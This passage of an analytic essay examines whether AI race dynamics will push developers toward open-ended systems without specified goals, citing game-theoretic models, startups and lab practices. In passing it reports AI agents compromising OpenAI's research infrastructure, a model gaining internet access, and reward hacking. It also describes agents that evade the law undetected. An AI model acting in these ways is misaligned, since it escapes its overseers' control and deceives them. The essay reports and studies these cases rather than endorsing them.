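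Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other not to run off after a rabbit. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race to build superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is low, but becomes a stag hunt above some threshold. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, neither side would want to break an agreement to hold back as long as it was sure the other was keeping it, but it is difficult to be sure.

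Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for a race that unfolds over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, meaning that the leader moves ahead by a limited distance and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

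So the assumption that open-ended systems are riskier partly weakens premise 5. Developers might not switch if the danger to themselves were grave, though a moderate danger that fell mostly on others would do little to stop them.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble pacing themselves if they can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, more information makes the race more dangerous, probably because the teams in that model choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Secrecy would be a serious problem for any agreement about open-ended systems, since a developer could run an open-ended search internally for months before releasing anything.

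Competition can also make developers too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes deploy AI too early but sometimes wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments. A developer unsure about open-ended systems might likewise let a competitor try one first.

### Selection without a decision

Open-ended systems might also spread without developers weighing the costs and benefits, if users of these systems outcompeted everyone else. Gwern makes a similar argument about autonomy in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool AI* only answers questions and leaves the actions to people, while an *agent AI* acts by itself.

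Agents are faster than tools because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each decision. If approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to imitate human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a simple proof that agents can do at least as well as tools, given enough data, because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is a tool.

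The same proof would support premise 5 only if a system that can pursue any goal used that freedom as its owner would wish. Such a system could then do at least as well as one limited to the owner's goal. Gwern's agents also maximize a reward, and the essay's examples of what people want from them are specific results, such as reaching a destination without having to drive. The essay supports the claim that competition favors autonomy, but an autonomous system can still have a specified goal. Even the claim about autonomy is open to dispute, and Gwern cites a 2019 report in which Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically.

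*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory more directly. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects competition to favor systems with fewer restrictions. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better. Companies would also give their agents increasingly broad tasks, moving from improving a page layout to finding new ways to make money.

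Hendrycks calls such broad tasks "open-ended goals", but somebody still has to specify them. An agent told to make money has a fixed objective in the ordinary sense, and a particularly dangerous one. The argument is therefore better evidence that competition will loosen the limits on AI systems than that it will remove their goals.

The outcome also depends on which systems spread, and these may not be the most capable ones. Suppose 1% of AI systems are open-ended and, because they are more capable, developers copy them 10% more often than other systems in each round. Open-ended systems would become the majority after 49 rounds. But if one in eight customers refused to use a system without a clear goal, the rate of copying would fall to 1.1 × 7/8, or about 96% of the rate for other systems, and open-ended systems would slowly disappear.

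#### What could counteract selection

Many buyers would presumably refuse, because they want a system that does what they ask. Hendrycks lists usefulness to the user among the traits that help an AI system spread, but adds that merely appearing useful helps too. Buyers are therefore a good safeguard only against faults they can detect. They also have little reason to pay to protect other people. A bank will avoid an agent that loses its customers' money, but it may not care whether the agent's developer has increased the risk of a global catastrophe.

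Liability and regulation can close part of that gap. In the two-developer example with a 10% advantage, a developer gains only 5 by switching, so a penalty of 6 for harm to outsiders would stop both from switching. Neither would pay the penalty, and each would keep 50 instead of 20. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Hendrycks thinks unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle that selection depends on, and also recommends designing the objectives of AI systems with great care.

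A developer with a clear lead can also be cautious without losing the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes no risks if everyone knows the teams' skills and its lead is at least e. But the developers behind it may be more tempted to gamble. Suppose the leader's system scores 100 and a rival's specified-goal system would score 90 and certainly lose. If the rival's open-ended search has a 30% chance of scoring 110 and otherwise scores 60, its average is only 75. The rival should still choose the open-ended search, because a 30% chance of winning is better than none. A developer who is behind might therefore switch even if open-ended systems are less capable on average, in which case premise 5 would not need premise 4.

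### Safety measures that developers can show

Race models mostly assume that developers trade safety against performance efficiently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when this is realistic. A developer who takes the risks seriously but has to keep up with a competitor will choose the measures that reduce risk most for the performance given up. The result is similar if concerned employees can negotiate over which measures the company adopts.

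Many developers, however, respond to pressure from regulators, outside assessors, the public or staff who have not studied the matter closely, which gives them a reason to choose whatever satisfies those people at the lowest cost. Suppose two measures cost the same. One prevents 10 units of expected harm, but only insiders can tell that it works. The other prevents 2 units and is easy to demonstrate to an auditor. A developer under outside pressure may well choose the second. Redwood Research therefore suggests judging many safety proposals by their political feasibility, which depends on their cost and on things like how easily outsiders can understand and verify them.

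This makes it harder to predict what would happen to specified goals. A rule that every AI system must have a written purpose is easy to explain and check. Developers might therefore follow it even if an open-ended system's advantage were well above the threshold at which they would otherwise switch. They might also keep the written purpose for auditors while making the search behind it more and more open-ended.

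### The gap that the models take for granted

These models vary precautions, budgets, research spending or speed, and assume that a developer can trade safety for a better chance of winning. None of them compares systems that have fixed objectives with open-ended ones. To apply them to premises 4 and 5, someone would have to measure how much more capable an open-ended system would be, which nobody has done.

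Even if open-ended search eventually gave developers a large advantage, it might come too late to help them win the race. If open-ended search took five years to overtake directed search, developers who expected the race to end in two years would have no competitive reason to use it.

The models also rarely let developers combine the two approaches. In the two-developer example, suppose each developer could use an open-ended search internally but release only systems with specified goals. If this gave a 6% advantage and did only 3 units of harm to each developer, a developer that did it would win 12 more units of the prize and lose 3 to the harm, for a net gain of 9. Switching completely would gain it only 5. Both developers would then choose the combination and end up with 44 each, even though the fully open-ended system is more capable. Developers in all these models choose the option with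 the best expected payoff, whereas under Premise 5 racing developers choose the more capable one.

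## What developers have chosen so far

If open-ended systems are more capable and premise 5 is right, companies racing to build superhuman AI should be moving away from specified goals. Their conduct is an imperfect test of this, because they act on beliefs that may be wrong and keep much of their work secret. But it can show whether any of them has visibly dropped stated objectives, and how much they will give up for safety when rivals are close.

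### A company founded on open-endedness

Some of the researchers who argued for open-ended AI have founded a company devoted to it, Recursive Superintelligence. The founders include Tim Rocktäschel, who wrote the 2024 position paper with Hughes and others, and Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist of Salesforce. In May 2026 the company announced that it had raised $650 million, and The Next Web (2026) reported a valuation of $4.65 billion. The team had fewer than 30 people, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026).

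Recursive predicted that the fastest path to superintelligence would be AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It planned to automate AI research first and then use the same approach in other sciences. The 2024 paper had made a similar forecast about combining open-ended algorithms with foundation models, so Rocktäschel held this view before he had a company to promote.

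It is harder to tell what the investors believe. Suppose a fund thinks Recursive has a 5% chance of becoming worth $200 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The company's expected value is then $10 billion, more than twice its valuation, so the fund should invest even though it expects Recursive to fail. The funding shows that investors think open-ended search is worth a gamble, but it is weak evidence that the method works better than the alternatives.

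Recursive's ambitions may also conflict with a condition in the 2024 paper, in which Hughes and colleagues wanted open-ended systems to help people keep understanding what the systems produce. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that Rocktäschel draws on the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. A company that wants to push research past this barrier will have to work hard to meet the paper's condition.

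### What its first system works toward

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which the company published in June, describes a system that automates research toward a "target objective". The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once, keeps useful information from earlier experiments and combines promising branches. The company tested it on three tasks:

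| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model in five minutes on one chip | Prediction error, in bits per byte of text | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a set level of error | Training time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips | Average score, where 1 is the estimated best possible | 0.699 | 0.754 |

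These all improve on strong earlier results, though the second does so by only about 3%. Several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents had worked together to produce the previous best result on the first task. Recursive's system also beat that result when it started from a much more basic program, cutting the error from 1.059 to 0.9344. Recursive cautions that the system may not have rediscovered the necessary techniques by itself, since its language models may already have learned many of them.

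All three tasks have a fixed measure of success. Recursive chose them partly because they have clear metrics, show little random variation and let it harden the evaluators against *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what the task was meant to require. The company had to remove some minor hacks from the previous best solution to the first task before measuring it for comparison.

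Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, Recursive's system combines a stated objective with a search that stores and recombines earlier work. The results show that this combination can produce state-of-the-art engineering. They don't show how much open-ended search contributed, because Recursive compared its system with other people's solutions, which took different amounts of effort and computation. They also can't show what would happen without a stated objective, because the system always had one.

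Recursive's aims go beyond such tasks. In a July talk, Socher (2026) distinguished genuinely self-improving research systems from short optimization runs like the first task. Socher's long-term aim is a "Eureka machine" that would make nearly all of humanity's inventions. That month Amazon also announced a $410 million, multi-year collaboration to supply Recursive with computing power. In the announcement, Recursive predicted that its system's advantage would compound as its research loops ran autonomously.

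Even the company's longer-term plans sound compatible with objectives. *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, an interview about Recursive, includes the remark that some kinds of improvement will never be finished, because one can always get better at programming or mathematics. The interviewee expects intelligence to have limits but thinks they are astronomically far away. Premise 2 is least plausible for goals such as getting better at mathematics, which a system might never complete.

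The same interview gives an example of how open-ended methods can spread without replacing specified goals. Rocktäschel had the idea of letting one AI system attack another in many different ways, so that developers could train the second system to resist them. The interviewee says all the major laboratories now use this method. The search for attacks rewards variety, but developers use it for the specified goal of making a particular system safer.

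### A larger bet on rewards

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and co-wrote *Reward is enough*, has raised even more money for a different approach. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The British government also invested, through its Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank, according to its technology department, DSIT.

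Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience, using reinforcement learning without pretraining or any other human data. Huang and Lin describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written on behalf of Sequoia, a venture capital firm that co-led the investment. Their main precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. They report that dropping human games raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker program would win only about one game in 1,800. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the lack of human data may not explain the whole gap. Still, AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than the earlier program while pursuing the same fixed objective.

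Silver agrees with critics of objectives that today's leading approach has a ceiling, but he attributes it to reliance on human data, not to objectives. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he imagines releasing a language model in a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat. Unless it could interact with the real world, the model would keep this error even if it kept improving its own code. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, and a system that learns for itself to a renewable one, because it can keep learning without limit. His remedy is to have systems learn from experience, which they can do while still maximizing a reward.

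#### Whether the rewards are fixed

Ineffable has said little about what its agents will be rewarded for. Silver told WIRED that they would learn to achieve goals and work together inside simulations, but was reluctant to describe the simulations. The best clue is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay that Huang and Lin call the company's guiding idea. It argues that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

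Silver and Sutton do warn of an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, but they blame developers' common practice of basing rewards on people's judgments of an AI system's answers before anyone has tried them out. If an expert underrates an unfamiliar treatment plan, training will steer the system away from that plan even if it would have worked. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards instead, which come from measuring what happens. A system that designs materials might earn rewards for their measured strength, and a language tutor for its students' exam results.

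They also suggest letting the reward change. If a user asks for help getting fit, a neural network could turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. If the reward at first depended mostly on steps, the agent might get the user to walk so much that they slept badly. Once the user complained, the network would give more weight to sleep.

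In this system, the agent's immediate reward changes as the user gives feedback, but the purpose of the changes is always to satisfy the user. Silver and Sutton note that one can treat the user's feedback as a single reward that forms the agent's overall objective. On that reading, the system has a fixed overall objective with changing targets beneath it, much like the controller that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed for directing an open-ended search.

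It isn't clear how Ineffable would apply this. An agent that starts from nothing in a simulation has no human users to satisfy, so somebody at the company will presumably have to decide what counts as success. Ineffable still plans to use rewards, and expects them to lead to endless discovery, which is close to what Recursive wants. According to premise 2, this method cannot produce it.

Investors' choices do not settle which company is right. The chipmaker NVIDIA invested in Recursive and, shortly after Ineffable launched, announced that it was also building reinforcement-learning infrastructure with Ineffable. Because NVIDIA sells chips, it can profit from both approaches, even if either eventually fails.

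### Who sets the goals at the largest laboratories

Both startups are tiny next to the leading developers. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November 2026. That is about 300 times Recursive's valuation in May. The largest laboratories' practice therefore matters more for premise 5. They have given AI systems a great deal of freedom over methods but much less over goals.

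According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, people at the company still supply the goals, but in engineering they no longer need to supply the method. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software.

In one of the company's regular tests, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the program must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

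Anthropic has also let agents choose their own experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. As on RSI Bench, the score was the share of a gap that the agents closed, here the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. The comparison favored the agents because they spent 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. Their result also did not transfer cleanly to the large models in Anthropic's products. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, while people chose the open problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents could therefore explore freely while working toward a fixed objective.

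OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

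#### Unwilling or unable

These practices might reflect a decision to keep control, or just the limits of current models. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. If people choose the goals for that reason, this division of labor may not last.

Claude may be improving at this too. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This does not show that Claude has better judgment than people, because the researchers picked moments when people had chosen badly. The improvement over five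 months is more informative, though the test covered only the choice of the next step in an investigation, not the choice of which investigation to start.

OpenAI intends to keep people in charge, at least formally. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks the most likely of three possible futures is one in which AI greatly speeds up research while people keep control of it. But competition could change these intentions and forecasts.

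### When choosing goals becomes the bottleneck

AI assistance already seems to be making research faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies. Laboratories may therefore be using methods they have not described publicly, including more open-ended ones.

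For now, progress like this gives developers a reason to keep stating goals, because the combination is working. But as AI makes the rest of the work faster, the time people take to choose directions matters more. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 5 of which go to choosing its direction, and AI speeds up only the other 95:

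| Speed of the other work | Length of the project | Share spent choosing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 days | 5% |
| 10 times faster | 14.5 days | 34% |
| 100 times faster | 6 days | 84% |

In the last case, a company that also let AI choose directions 100 times faster could finish a project every day, while its rival finished one every six days. Gwern similarly argues that tools lose to agents because people take time to approve decisions. This speed advantage is the most plausible way for competition to weaken human control over goals.

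But the faster company would come out ahead only if more than about one in six of the AI's choices were worthwhile, assuming that every direction people chose was worthwhile. Experiments also use computing power, which OpenAI expects may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. The faster company would need enough computing power to run six projects in the time its rival ran one. If computing power were the main limit, five days of careful human thought might be worth the delay.

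A company could also set the overall goal and let a system choose the projects. It might tell the system to lower the prediction error of its next model and let it decide which experiments to run, which is roughly how Recursive's system works. Competition could then lead companies to remove people from more and more decisions while still giving their systems a stated objective.

### What companies have given up for safety

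Premise 5 also depends on racing developers putting capability ahead of other concerns. Their safety policies partly support this. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

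Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025, which applied if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. The same reasoning applies in the race models where the first dangerous system does most of the harm. The policy also committed Anthropic to acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate.

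Both companies have since changed their safety rules, so these clauses are better evidence of their past reasoning than of their current commitments. The clauses suggest that each company was willing to accept the disadvantages of safeguards as long as its rivals did not gain too much by going without them. But they cover safeguards rather than objectives, and a company could relax every safeguard and still give its systems specified goals.

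OpenAI appeared more willing to accept setbacks in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened security and monitoring. The computing power it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

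A later restriction delayed work on one class of model but barely reduced OpenAI's total computing power for reinforcement learning. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks, so it required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%.

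OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Stopping frontier training for eleven days while rivals kept working was a sacrifice, so developers do not always put speed first.

The sacrifice was limited, though, because both pauses were short and followed security failures that had already happened, and the danger was partly to OpenAI itself. In race models, even a selfish developer holds back when it would suffer much of the harm. A harder test of restraint would be a pause long enough for a rival to take the lead, or one that mainly protected other people.

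Some developers say they need outside help to slow down for longer. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, Scientific American reported. Anthropic co-founder Clark describes a later statement in which about 1,337 people working in AI asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. The signatories included senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their request suggests that many people at these companies feel the competitive pressure that premise 5 describes and do not expect their employers to resist it alone.
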